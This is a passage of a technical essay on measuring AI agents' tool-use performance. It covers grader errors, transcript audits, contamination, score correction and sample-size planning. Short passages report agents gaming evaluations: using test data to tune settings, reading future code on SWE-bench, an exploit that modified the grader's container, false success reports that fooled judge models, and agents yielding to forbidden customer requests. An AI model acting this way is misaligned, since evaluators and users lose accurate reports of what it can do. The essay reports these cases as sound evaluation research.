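func_yep(mfmjsy=731)  →  284
func_ayj(riivq=284)   →  559
```

The grader accepts only 559. If the model passes a wrong value to `func_ayj`, the function returns a random wrong number with no warning. A model that guesses a three-digit number is right about once in 900 tries.

Maekawa and colleagues tested seven models, all now well behind the best. They varied the depth and the distractors and generated five graphs for each setting, which gives between 200 and 500 runs per model for each number of required functions. The table shows the success rates for four of the models:

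| Model | 5 functions | 10 functions | 20 functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.5% | 38.2% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.5% | 14.4% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 8.2% | 3.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 2.2% | 0.2% |

GPT-5's success rate fell by more than the extra steps alone would explain. If each step succeeded independently with the same probability, a rate of 72.5% for five functions would imply 53% for ten and 28% for 20. The actual rates were much lower, so individual steps must have become less reliable in the longer tasks.

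The arrangement of the functions mattered as much as their number. With ten required functions, GPT-5 succeeded almost 90% of the time at depth 1, where nine functions feed directly into the last one, but less than 30% of the time at depths from 4 to 8. For most models, connected distractors lowered success the most. GPT-5 did slightly better with disconnected distractors than with none, but this difference may be due to chance.

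The controlled design also let the researchers find and test a cause of failure. GPT-5 never called a function that didn't exist, but about 80% of its faulty calls used a value it hadn't yet obtained. The researchers then changed the functions so that every reply also listed the values found so far. On tasks with five required functions and only connected distractors, GPT-5's success rate rose from 62.5% to 81.3%. The design implies 80 runs, so successes rose from 50 to 65.

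No set of real tasks allows such a clean comparison, because real tasks with longer chains also differ in subject, wording and tools. But FuncBenchGen also removes most of what makes a tool understandable, such as a name like `find_hotel` that suggests when to use it. Guo and colleagues found that better descriptions help agents considerably, and in Elder and colleagues' renaming experiments, agents failed almost completely when they had neither meaningful names nor clear descriptions. A low score on FuncBenchGen could therefore reflect trouble with meaningless labels as well as with long chains. Real functions also tend to return an error when they receive bad input, and real work includes conditions and repetition, which FuncBenchGen lacks. Its scores can help explain why agents fail, but they don't estimate θ for any real population of tasks.

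The paper calls the method contamination-free, which is true of the individual tasks. But the program is public, so a developer could train a model on millions of its tasks. A new random graph would then test the model only on new requests in a familiar format and environment.

Generators can also produce tasks in a more realistic setting. *Navital Gym* (2026), a test of office and payment tasks from India, has generators for five of its six task sets. A team could do the same with the τ-bench shop by drawing new customers, orders and prices and having a program compute the correct outcome. The number of templates then limits how much information the test can provide. If tasks from the same template were as strongly correlated as in Qiu's maths example (0.74), 20 templates would provide no more information than 27 independent tasks, however many tasks the team generated from them.

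### What a gap between public and private scores means

Many benchmarks have both public and private tasks, partly so that a difference between the two scores can reveal leaks. On MCP-Atlas, the public score minus the private score ranged from −0.8 to +9.6 points across 20 models. The average gap was 8.4 points for OpenAI's models, 5.2 for Google's and 4.8 for Anthropic's. Bandi and colleagues are cautious about what causes these gaps, with good reason.

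For a single model that scores about 70%, the difference between two random halves of 500 tasks each has a standard error of 2.9 points, so a gap of five points could be luck. The 20 gaps also aren't independent evidence, because all the models attempted the same tasks and a slightly easier public half would help nearly all of them.

Training on the published tasks can't explain the gap for at least one model, o3 Pro. OpenAI released o3 Pro in June 2025, before Scale AI introduced MCP-Atlas that September and later published half of it. Yet o3 Pro's gap is at least 7.0 points, the smallest for any OpenAI model. Luck in the split isn't a satisfying explanation either, because the average gap over all the models is between five and six points. A random split would typically produce only about two points if about half the variance in the results comes from difficulty that the models share. The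 two halves may differ in some other way, for example because the published tasks were checked more before release.

Evaluators can avoid much of this uncertainty by measuring the gap between public and secret scores before they publish anything. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai law, has a public part, a secret part for the leaderboard and a reserve of 672 questions that will replace the secret part if it leaks. Its developers ran 13 models on the full benchmark and confirmed that the parts were similarly difficult. If a later model does much better on the public part, a difference in difficulty is unlikely to be the cause. For MCP-Atlas, the gaps for models that finished training before the release could serve as the same kind of baseline.

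A high correlation between public and private scores is less reassuring. *GreekMMLU* (2026), a test of knowledge in Greek, reports correlations of about 0.99 across models. But if every model had gained ten points from leaked public questions, the correlation would be just as high. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) found a correlation of 0.89 across subject areas for Claude Opus 4.7, although the agent scored higher on the full set of tasks than on the public part. The paper attributes this gap to the public part including all the tasks in the hardest tier. Such a gap could hide a leak, because easier private tasks would offset the advantage of having seen the public ones.

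### The dispute over secrecy

The argument for secret tests is that developers can't train a model on tasks they have never had. *TRUCE* (2024) makes this argument but describes two obstacles. Companies usually won't hand over their models, so someone has to be trusted with either the model or the tasks. Outsiders also can't check the quality of secret tasks.

Running a private test on a hosted model means sending the tasks to the company that hosts it. Navital Labs, which made Navital Gym, has 321 public tasks and 181 private ones. It runs the private tasks only on its own computers and doesn't send them to free hosted services. The company describes this as its practice, not a technical guarantee. The precaution protects the tasks, but it means the company can't test many of the leading models on them.

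Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, object that many organisations running secret tests have a conflict of interest, because they sell data or services to the companies whose models they rank. They also argue that a firm's expert annotators have shared preferences, so a model trained on that firm's data will tend to do well on its tests. A test could therefore favour some models even if it never leaked. These are reasons to suspect bias, not measurements of it, but secrecy makes any bias hard for outsiders to measure.

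Keeping a test private also hides ordinary mistakes. EvalScope prints a sample item from ToolBench-Static, a request for party venues in a city centre, whose answer key passes "city center" to an argument defined as an IP address. Anyone can spot this error because the item is public, but with a private test, readers have to rely on the organisation's own checks. The Navital Gym paper gives neither scores for the private tasks nor an account of how the company built them.

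Developers may also ignore a test they can't run themselves. GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, keeps its test answers private. *VeRO* (2026), a study of agents that improve other agents, notes that researchers therefore evaluate on GAIA's public validation tasks, and it does the same.

Publishing a random half of the tasks answers the objection about mistakes fairly well. If outsiders find faults in 40 of 500 public tasks, the private half probably has a similar number, with a 95% range of roughly 23 to 57. The organisation then has to find and correct the faults in the private half, since fixing only the public tasks would create a gap between public and private scores that looks like contamination. Publishing half the tasks doesn't remove a conflict of interest, which would require someone independent of both the test's owner and the model companies to inspect the private tasks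 and repeat some of the runs.

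## Grading errors and what reading transcripts is for

A grader can fail a run in which the agent did the job (a false failure) or pass a run in which the agent didn't (a false pass). To find out how often a grader makes these errors, evaluators have to compare its verdicts with what the agents did, which usually means reading transcripts.

### How graders go wrong

The strictest graders compare the agent's calls with a list of expected calls. If the list contains one request for a three-day forecast and the agent requests each day separately, the grader marks the run as failed even though the user gets the same answer.

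A grader that compares databases at the end of the run avoids this problem, because the agent's route doesn't affect the grade. But if it compares the whole database, any difference fails the run, even one that no user would notice. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) examined 50 multi-turn tasks from version 4 of BFCL. The grader failed 25 runs, 20 of them because the final state didn't match. In some of those 20 runs, the agent had left out a required action. In others, the only difference was punctuation or a field unrelated to the request, or the test stopped before the agent could correct a mistake. The paper doesn't give a count for each group.

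A grader that searches for a required string can fail a correct answer if the string is wrong. In one τ²-bench task, a customer cancels two flight reservations and asks what their other upcoming flights cost in total. The two remaining reservations cost $402 and $306, and the agent answered $708. The answer key required the string "1628", a total that includes reservations the customer was cancelling. The agent failed the task even though it had made all five expected calls and left the database in the right state.

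An answer key can also be too narrow because the policy behind it is unclear. One of τ²-bench's airline rules forbids changes to basic economy flights, and another lets any customer move to a higher cabin. The policy doesn't specify whether a customer may upgrade first and then change the flight. Cao found that seven of the 50 airline tasks depend on gaps like this, where more than one action is defensible but the key accepts only one. None of the 114 retail tasks has the problem, because the shop's tools reject the doubtful actions. τ³-bench revised two tasks that depend on the upgrade question and gave them opposite answers. It used the customers' instructions to settle each one and left the policy unchanged.

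A language-model judge can accept many routes and wordings, but it may also accept an agent's false report of success. Mo and colleagues found that this error accounted for 45% of the disagreements between their LiveMCPBench judge and people. Another 30% were about whether an answer was complete. Some judges' criteria also change from run to run. The OpenBench software's version of LiveMCPBench calls a model twice for each task, once to write a list of key points and once to check the run against that list, so two identical runs can be graded against different requirements.

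### An audit of four benchmarks

Vaghasiya and colleagues had three experts review transcripts from four benchmarks. The agent was Kimi-K2.6 on the retail tasks and MiniMax-M2.7 on the rest.

| Test | How it grades | Tasks reviewed | Verdicts the experts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, retail | Database and text checks | 112 | 11 (9.8%) |
| MCP-Atlas | Judge model, claim by claim | 89 | 12 (13.5%) |
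| BFCL v4 | Calls and simulated state | 200 | 40 (20.0%) |
| LiveMCPBench | Judge model | 95 | 29 (30.5%) |
| All | | 496 | 92 (18.5%) |

False passes and false failures partly cancel out, so a disagreement rate of 18.5% doesn't mean scores are off by 18.5 points. The retail tasks had eight false failures and three false passes, so the agent's score was too low by five tasks, or 4.5 points. The paper doesn't give this split for the other three tests.

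The audit's error rates may be wrong, because the paper doesn't make clear how cases were selected and reviewed. One passage describes experts labelling each "flagged instance", while another describes a review of every task. The choice of tasks hardly matters for LiveMCPBench and retail, since the audit covered all 95 LiveMCPBench tasks and 112 of the 114 retail tasks. But if the experts looked closely only at suspicious verdicts in those tasks, the true error rates would be higher than reported. The 200 BFCL items and 89 MCP-Atlas tasks come from much larger sets, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers chose them. If they favoured suspicious cases, the reported error rates for BFCL and MCP-Atlas are too high.

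The three experts spent 89 hours in total, or about three and a half minutes each per task if all of them read every transcript. Vaghasiya and colleagues don't report how often the experts agreed before settling their differences, or whether the experts could see the grader's verdict. People reading airline transcripts in Im's study agreed on policy compliance only 65% of the time, so some of the 92 disagreements may be the experts' mistakes.

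The paper's examples also raise doubts. It presents the task with the $708 answer as a retail task, but the task involves flight reservations, which belong to the airline domain. In its example of a false pass, a customer asks to return two orders, and the agent transfers the customer to a human without returning anything. The run passes because the answer key specifies an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing can pass too. But the agent may have been right if the shop's rules forbid those returns, and the paper doesn't discuss the rules. The experts judged whether the agent achieved the user's objective, which is a poor criterion for tasks where the agent should refuse.

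Vaghasiya and colleagues also offer a rival benchmark, Tool-Veritas, which gives them an interest in finding fault with the older tests. They report that its verdicts matched expert judgement in 401 of 420 cases (95.5%), but they don't treat the comparison with the older tests as controlled because Tool-Veritas uses different tasks and mostly different models. They plan to release the transcripts, which would let others check the labels.

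The LiveMCPBench figure has some independent support. Mo and colleagues, whose interest is opposite to the auditors', found that GPT-4.1 Mini, the default judge in OpenBench, agreed with people about 75% of the time when it judged that benchmark. The 25% disagreement rate is well within the audit's uncertainty range of 22% to 40%, around an estimate of 30.5% on 95 tasks. The examples establish that the graders make several kinds of mistakes, but the rates for each benchmark are much less certain.

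### Twenty-three reruns of LiveMCPBench

Vaghasiya and colleagues also ran all of LiveMCPBench 23 times with the same settings. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with an average of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. With that much variation, two runs of the same agent would differ by at least 7.6 points about a third of the time.

Each rerun included new attempts by the agent as well as new judgements, so the spread doesn't show how unstable the judge is. Vaghasiya and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix. Measuring the judge's instability separately requires grading the same transcripts repeatedly, as Ma and colleagues did for MM-ToolSandBox.

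The spread is surprisingly large even if both the agent and the judge contribute to it. If the results on the 95 tasks are independent within a run, the standard deviation can't exceed √(0.694 · 0.306/95), or 4.7 points, however erratic the agent and the judge are. The observed 5.4 points, estimated from 23 runs, is compatible with a true value between 4.2 and 7.6, so the excess may be chance. It could also come from something that affected many tasks in the same run, such as a server or website outage.

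The results of the reruns don't apply to the protocol that Mo and colleagues published, which used key points checked by people and a different judge, DeepSeek-V3. Their paper has better evidence on how much the judge matters. When they regraded the same transcripts with Qwen2.5-72B, the ranking of the 12 models barely changed, but every score fell, from one point for Claude Sonnet 4 to almost 13 for GPT-4.1 Mini.

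### Half of the airline tasks

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, examined the 50 airline tasks of the original τ-bench, using transcripts from 13 agents. They found faults in 25 tasks. Nine had answer keys that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous customer instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. One key, for example, required the agent to cancel a reservation whose date had already passed. Leaving out these 25 tasks raised average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%. The researchers conclude that the original test had understated the agents' capability by about half.

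Part of this rise comes from how they searched for faulty tasks. They began with tasks on which the agents succeeded less than 5% of the time and tasks on which better agents did worse, and used these to develop their criteria for a fault. Removing tasks with very low scores raises the average whether or not the tasks are faulty. The two averages imply that pass^5 on the removed tasks was 1.6%. Deleting the 25 lowest-scoring tasks without reading any transcripts would have given an average between 40.0% and 41.6%.

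The faults are well supported. A task with an impossible answer key should have a success rate near zero, so low scores are a sensible place to start looking. Kirgis and colleagues finished their review before discovering that Cuadron and colleagues had already checked the same tasks by hand. The earlier check flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which Kirgis and colleagues also flagged, while two unrelated lists would share about 12. Language models were less selective. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, 12 of which Kirgis and colleagues considered sound, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, including nine they considered sound.

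But a list of faults doesn't show how well the agents would have done if the tasks had been sound. Finding that out requires repairing the tasks and rerunning the agents. The models also looked for faults only in failed runs, so they couldn't find any false passes. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which keeps 26 of the 50 tasks, may therefore still include some that an agent can pass without doing the work.

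### What one transcript can prove

The transcript with the $708 answer proves that the answer key for that task is wrong. One counterexample is enough, no matter how someone found it. The error affects every agent that attempts the task, and the test's owner can correct it for all of them. The same transcript is almost no evidence about how often the grader makes mistakes or how often the agent succeeds, because estimating those rates takes a sample of transcripts.

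Reading transcripts can show whether a score measures what people think it measures, even when the reader starts with the strangest cases. Kirgis and colleagues list several examples from other researchers, none of which would have been apparent from the final scores alone. On CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce results from scientific papers, the grader accepted too narrow a range of numbers and understated Opus 4.5's accuracy by 17%. On SWE-bench, some agents found the future version of the code in the project's history. In a cybersecurity test, installing missing Python packages raised performance by 10%.

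Transcripts also contain behaviour that the grader doesn't score. In 13 of the airline tasks, the customer pushes for something the policy forbids. Kirgis and colleagues used a language model to find every run in which the agent gave in. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in roughly four times as often, which would matter to an airline choosing between them. Comparing these rates required a count over all the runs rather than a few striking conversations.

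### Testing a grader before any agent does

Evaluators can find many faults before the test begins by grading attempts whose correct verdict they already know. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, did this for several benchmarks. For each programming task they graded the correct patch, an empty patch, and the correct patch with one line missing. For τ²-bench they used reference solutions, an agent's run, the same run without its last change to the database, and an empty run. They then applied some or all of these conditions, depending on the benchmark:

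1. The grader accepts the reference solution.
2. It accepts some attempts and rejects others.
3. If someone deletes one of its checks, at least one attempt exposes the change.
4. A person has examined every verdict that contradicts the intended one.
5. Three repeated gradings agree.

The attempt with one step missing is especially useful, because a careless grader is more likely to accept something almost right than something empty.

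Zhang and colleagues also had language models write graders from the task description and the starting environment, without seeing a reference solution or the official tests. These mostly erred by rejecting correct solutions, so tests of such graders should include correct solutions in several different forms. With the same model, GLM-5.2, agreement with the official τ²-bench verdicts ranged from 0.16 to 0.79 in Cohen's kappa, depending on the instructions and software around the model. The researchers' own system scored 0.79, but they had developed it on those tasks. On two benchmarks they hadn't used for development, it scored 0.47 and 0.55, still ahead of the alternatives.

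Ordinary attempts at a task don't test whether the grader can be cheated. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified without solving any task. It worked because the grader ran its tests in a container that the agent could modify.

Evaluators also need to check that each task has a solution. Before releasing *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), its developers reviewed all 580 tasks by hand and corrected 101 of them. A person then completed some of the tasks that every model had failed in every run. Tasks with a zero success rate are worth checking this way because they may be either very hard or broken.

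Testing a grader on cases with known answers, such as a reference solution or a run with its last step cut off, can expose a fault. It doesn't give the grader's error rate in real use, because these cases aren't typical successes or failures.

### Reading as measurement

To estimate the error rate, evaluators need a random sample of real transcripts. Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ToolRobustBench*, read 140 records, ten from each of 14 kinds of disturbance to a tool call. This guarantees that every kind appears, but the sample contains many heavily disturbed and failed cases, so the researchers warn that it can't show how common difficult cases are in the whole test. Evaluators who also want to look at suspicious cases can keep them separate from the random sample. *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026), a study of text retrieval, gave its readers 100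 random requests shuffled together with some chosen for special reasons, and calculated the readers' agreement on the random ones only.

Readers also need a written rubric, so that they all answer the same question. Kirgis and colleagues suggest starting with a general question and narrowing it to precise conditions while reading examples. The final rubric then has to work on transcripts that nobody used to write it, because it is in effect part of the grader, and its writers can fit it too closely to the transcripts they have seen. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) sets out the same rule for checking automatic labels of individual tool calls.

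The readers shouldn't see the grader's verdict. Someone who knows that a run failed will look for the reason and may find one in harmless behaviour. At least two people should read each transcript independently, and the report should give their agreement before any discussion. The usual statistic is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of transcripts on which the readers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each says "pass". Suppose two readers each pass 60 of 100 transcripts and agree on 88. Then p_e is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and kappa is 0.75. If they each pass 95 of 100 and agree on 92, p_e is 0.905 and kappa is only 0.16. The second pair agrees more often, but almost entirely because both usually say "pass". They have hardly shown that they can recognise the same failures.

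The same statistic can compare readers with a grader. Zheng and colleagues hid the automatic labels from readers and found that the readers and the grader agreed 89.5% of the time on whether the task succeeded, with a kappa of 0.78. This covers only 86 of the 140 records, because they left out those that the readers found unclear. If the grader was wrong on all 54 others, agreement would fall to 55%. This extreme case shows why *Beyond Task Success* recommends reporting undetermined cases separately. The experts in *LiveMCP-101* (2025) also worked without seeing the judge model's scores, and their kappa with it exceeded 0.85 for final results and 0.78 for transcripts. That version of kappa gives partial credit for near misses, so it isn't directly comparable with the others.

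A random sample of 100 transcripts gives only a moderately precise estimate of the grader's error rate. If the grader is wrong on about 18% of them, the 95% confidence interval extends nearly eight percentage points to each side. Several runs of the same task add less information than the same number of runs of different tasks, since a wrong answer key will usually cause the same error each time.

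### Correcting a score for known errors

Once readers have measured a grader's errors, evaluators can correct the score. They need two numbers. Sensitivity, q₁, is the share of truly successful runs that the grader passes. Specificity, q₀, is the share of truly failed runs that it fails. If the true success rate is θ, the expected observed rate is

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀).

The first term counts the successes that pass and the second counts the failures that pass by mistake. Solving for θ gives

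θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1).

This formula is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges. If the observed rate is 60%, the sensitivity is 90% and the specificity is 95%, the corrected rate is 0.55/0.85, or about 65%. As a check, 1,000 runs at the corrected rate contain 647 successes, of which 582 pass, and 353 failures, of which 18 pass, for a total of 600 passes.

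With these error rates, the grader understates any success rate above one third and overstates any below it. An agent that really succeeds 20% of the time would score 22%, and one that succeeds 95% of the time would score 86%. No agent could be expected to score above 90%, so scores on a leaderboard can appear to stop improving because of grading errors.

The correction adds uncertainty, because sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. Lee and colleagues give the variance as

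Var(θ) ≈ [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² · q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² · q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)²,

where n is the number of graded tasks, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of true successes and true failures that people have labelled in a separate sample. With 200 tasks and 100 labelled transcripts, of which 65 are successes and 35 are failures, the standard error is 5.2 points. Lee and colleagues' interval, which includes an adjustment for small samples, runs from 54% to 75%. The uncorrected interval of 53% to 67% is narrower, but it ignores the grader's errors.

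The table gives the standard error in percentage points for the same example, with labelled transcripts drawn at random.

| Labelled transcripts | 200 tasks | 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| 400 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| Error rates known exactly | 4.1 | 1.8 |

A correction based on too few transcripts can make the score less accurate. The uncorrected score in this example is 4.7 points too low on average. Including the sampling error for 200 tasks, its typical error is 5.8 points, slightly less than the 6.1 points for a score corrected using 50 transcripts.

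Evaluators can often get a better estimate by reading transcripts from the test itself, sampled by verdict. Someone other than the readers draws 50 runs that the grader passed and 50 that it failed, then shuffles them. In the example, about 97% of the passed runs and 16% of the failed runs would be real successes. Weighting these by the shares of runs that the grader passed and failed gives 0.6 · 0.97 + 0.4 · 0.16, or about 65% again. With 200 tasks, the standard error is 3.8 points, compared with 5.2 for the Rogan–Gladen estimator with the same number of labels. But the 97% and 16% depend on how good the agent is, so another agent needs a new sample.

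A grader's sensitivity and specificity can carry over to other agents if its errors depend only on whether a run succeeded, as Lee and colleagues point out. They did not carry over in Fiedler's *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), which used language models to judge two other models' answers to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style test. One judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.38 for one model's answers and only 1.09 for the other's, where a sum of 1 means the verdicts carry no information. When Fiedler corrected the results for both models with the same error rates, the better model looked clearly worse.

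Grading error rates probably differ between models in tool-use tests too. When Cao left out the seven airline tasks with unclear rules, GPT-5's score rose by 4.5 points while two other models gained less than one point each. That comparison rests on only 28 runs per model, but the regraded LiveMCPBench transcripts show a similar pattern.

Suppose agents A and B both succeed 65% of the time, and the grader's specificity is 95% for both. Its sensitivity is 90% for A but 80% for B, perhaps because B phrases correct answers in a way the grader more often marks wrong. A would score 60.3% and B 53.8%, a gap of 6.5 points. Correcting both scores with A's error rates would widen the gap to 7.6 points. Readers have to label a sample of each agent's transcripts to find out that the agents are equally good.

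## A worked design with sample sizes and costs

A hypothetical company has an assistant that handles office requests for its staff, such as moving a meeting and emailing everyone affected. Its developers have built a new version with a different model and rewritten tool descriptions, and the company must decide whether to switch to it.

### The claim and the smallest gain worth finding

The company wants to know whether the new version completes more requests than the old one. Because it adopts several new applications a year, it also wants to know whether any improvement extends to applications the developers haven't worked with. The team treats these as two claims, the main one covering 40 applications, 20 familiar to the developers and 20 new to them, and the second covering only the 20 new ones.

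The old version passes about two thirds of the team's existing tasks. Both versions cost the same to run, so any real gain would justify switching. The team decides that the test must be able to detect a gain of nine percentage points, because a gain of that size would remove more than a quarter of the failures.

If the new version cost more to run, a gain above zero wouldn't be enough. Suppose it cost 8 cents more per request and each failure wasted $2 of staff time. The company would break even at a gain of $0.08/$2, or four percentage points, and the whole confidence interval would have to lie above that.

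### The split, the baselines and the grader

The developers keep their 50 existing tasks as a development set. Two colleagues who don't work on the assistant write 200 new tasks, five for each application. The test uses local copies of the applications, which the harness resets before every run. The model's training data may include public documentation for some of the new applications, so the writers choose in-house applications where they can.

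This split is almost the reverse of the advice from a group of government bodies, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its *Best Practice* (2026) suggests, as a rule of thumb, two to five items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation. Those shares suit someone tuning prompts on a large existing benchmark. Here the precision of the result depends on the held-out tasks, so the team spends most of its money on them.

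The developers use coding agents to improve prompts, and those agents mustn't be able to open the held-out files either. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked agents to improve scientific machine-learning models using the original code and data. On 5 of 12 pilot tasks, the agents gamed the evaluation, for example by using test data to choose settings. The researchers then blocked the agents' access to the test data and had a separate agent do the scoring, and their audits flagged no further cases. The separation costs very little, though it may not explain all of the improvement, because the researchers had also repaired the benchmarks.

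Before sealing the set, the writers run two baselines. An agent that does nothing passes 11 tasks, all of which call for a refusal, so the writers add a check that the agent explains why it refused. The old version, run without its tools, passes six tasks, so the writers replace those tasks.

The grader compares each application's final state with every acceptable end state, and a judge model checks any explanation. The grader ignores the agent's claim to have finished. For each office task, the writers confirm that the grader accepts a reference solution and rejects both an empty run and that solution without its last step.

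### Dividing a budget between tasks and runs

Suppose writing a task costs a dollars and running it once costs b. With n tasks and m runs of each, the bill is n(a + bm). The variance of the score is (B + W/m)/n, where B is the variance between tasks and W the variance within them. A budget of C dollars buys n = C/(a + bm) tasks, so the variance is

(B + W/m)(a + bm)/C = (Ba + Wb + Bbm + Wa/m)/C.

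Only the last two terms depend on m. One rises with m and the other falls, and their sum is smallest when they are equal. Setting Bbm = Wa/m gives

m = √(Wa/(Bb)).

This formula doesn't include the budget, so a team with more money should add tasks and keep the number of runs per task the same.

To estimate B and W, the team runs the old version twice on its 50 development tasks. The two runs disagree on 11 tasks, so W is about 0.11. A success rate of two thirds makes B + W about 0.22, so B is also about 0.11. A task costs $50 to write and check, and a run costs $2, so the best number of runs is √(50/2), or five. The table shows what $12,000 buys when the team tests a single version:

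| Runs per task | Tasks | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 230 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 214 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 200 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 171 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 133 | 2.9 |

Anything from three to ten runs works almost equally well, so rough estimates of B and W are good enough. The price of a task matters more. If a program could generate tasks for $5 each, the best number of runs would fall to between one and two.

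### Two versions on the same tasks

When two versions attempt the same tasks, each task costs a + 2bm. If B and W are the same for both versions, the variance of the difference between their scores is (ω² + 2W/m)/n. Here ω² = 2B(1 − r), and r is the correlation between the two versions' success probabilities across tasks. The same steps as before give

m = √(Wa/(ω²b)).

The more alike the versions are, the more runs each task should get, because pairing cancels the difficulty of the tasks but not the luck within runs. For a budget of $14,000, the best designs are:

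| Correlation r | Runs per version | Tasks | Standard error (points) | With 259 tasks run once (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 200 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 170 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| 0.9 | 11 | 148 | 1.7 | 3.1 |

Miller gives a similar example with 198 questions. Running each version ten times instead of once lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points, or from 12.9 to 6.8 with the corrected value of ω².

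The office team assumes a correlation of 0.5, since the two versions use different models. It also allows for tasks that share an application. In an earlier comparison, the differences on such tasks had a correlation of 0.05, which with five tasks per application gives a design effect of 1.2. The number of tasks needed to detect a nine-point gain with 80% power is

2.8² · 1.2 · (0.11 + 0.22/5)/0.09² ≈ 179.

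The planned 200 tasks are therefore enough for the main claim, with a standard error of 3.0 points. For the 100 tasks on new applications, the standard error is 4.3 points, so the test can reliably detect only gains of 12 points or more. Detecting a gain of nine points would take about 80 more tasks and cost $5,600. The team decides not to add them, knowing that the evaluation may not settle the second claim.

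### Fixing the analysis in advance

Before anyone runs the held-out tasks, the team writes down how it will analyse them and sends a dated copy to a colleague in another department. The plan has six rules:

1. A task's score is the share of its five runs that pass, and the result is the average difference between the new and old versions.
2. The standard error comes from the averages for each application. The 95% interval extends 2.02 standard errors to each side for all 40 applications and 2.09 for the 20 new ones, slightly more than the usual 1.96 because there are so few groups.
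3. The team tests the second claim only if the main result is significant. This keeps the chance of any false positive at 5%.
4. A run that times out is a failure. If a server breaks down, the team repeats every run of both versions from that period.
5. Only the task writers may remove a faulty task. They decide without seeing the scores, and the removal applies to both versions.
6. The team adds no tasks or runs after seeing a result.

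*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026) offers a general protocol for registering such plans, aimed particularly at small and medium-sized teams. Evaluators can change a registered plan but must record and justify the changes. The paper's evidence that registration reduces false positives comes from other fields, including medicine and psychology. Registration addresses the same problem in AI evaluation, where evaluators can also choose an analysis after seeing the results.

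The International Network also recommends drafting the results report before gaining access to the model. The office team prepares its results table with empty cells and writes a concluding sentence for each possible outcome.

### The results and the sentences they permit

The team runs both versions over the same three days, alternating between them. The 2,000 runs give these results:

| Applications | Tasks | Old version | New version | Gain (points) | 95% interval |
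|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 200 | 63.4% | 72.0% | 8.6 | 2.5 to 14.7 |
| 20 new to the developers | 100 | 58.2% | 63.4% | 5.2 | −3.8 to 14.2 |
| 20 familiar | 100 | 68.6% | 80.6% | 12.0 | 3.0 to 21.0 |

The team can report that, across the 40 applications, the new version completed 8.6 percentage points more of the requests than the old one (95% interval 2.5 to 14.7). The company can switch, since any real gain was enough to justify it. If the new version had cost 8 cents more per request, it would have needed a gain of four percentage points to break even, which falls inside the interval. The team could then have said that the new version was better, but not that it was worth the price.

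The result for the new applications is inconclusive. The data are compatible with anything from a loss of four points to a gain of 14, so we don't know whether the new version is better with applications its developers haven't worked with. We also can't conclude that the improvement doesn't extend to new tools, because the gains on familiar and new applications differ by 6.8 points, with a standard error of about six points.

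A statistically insignificant result can still be informative. If the new version had scored one point lower than the old version on the new applications, the interval would have run from −10 to 8. The team could then have said that a nine-point gain was unlikely.

Two people also read 50 runs of each version, half of which the grader had passed, without knowing the verdicts or the version. They found three grading errors in each group of 50. If the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both versions, its errors make a real gain look smaller but can't create one. The readers found no sign that the grader favours one version, but they could easily have missed a moderate difference. Using each version's 50 runs to correct its score would raise the standard error of the gain from 3.0 to about 5.2 points, so the team reports the uncorrected gain and the grading errors.

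### Looking early and adding tasks

The inconclusive result may tempt the team to write another 100 tasks on new applications and test all 200 together. If the two versions were equally good, the first test would have a 5% chance of a significant result. Testing again after doubling the data gives chance a second opportunity and raises the total to 8.3%. The rate keeps rising with every equally spaced look at the growing data:

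| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |

The same rates apply to a team that plans 200 tasks but checks the result along the way and stops as soon as it is significant. Stopping early also exaggerates the gain, just as reporting only significant results does. If the true gain is four points and the team checks after 100 tasks, the measured gain will average almost 11 points in the tests that stop there.

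A team that wants to look at its results twice can use stricter thresholds. Stuart Pocock's 1977 method requires a difference of 2.18 standard errors at both looks. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's 1979 method requires 2.80 at the halfway point and 1.98 at the end. It rarely stops a test early, but its final threshold is hardly stricter than the usual 1.96. Both methods keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%, provided the team chooses the method before the first look.

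The office team didn't plan a second look, so the clean way to settle its second claim is to run a new test. The team would need about 180 fresh tasks on other new applications, at a cost of $12,600, and would analyse them separately.

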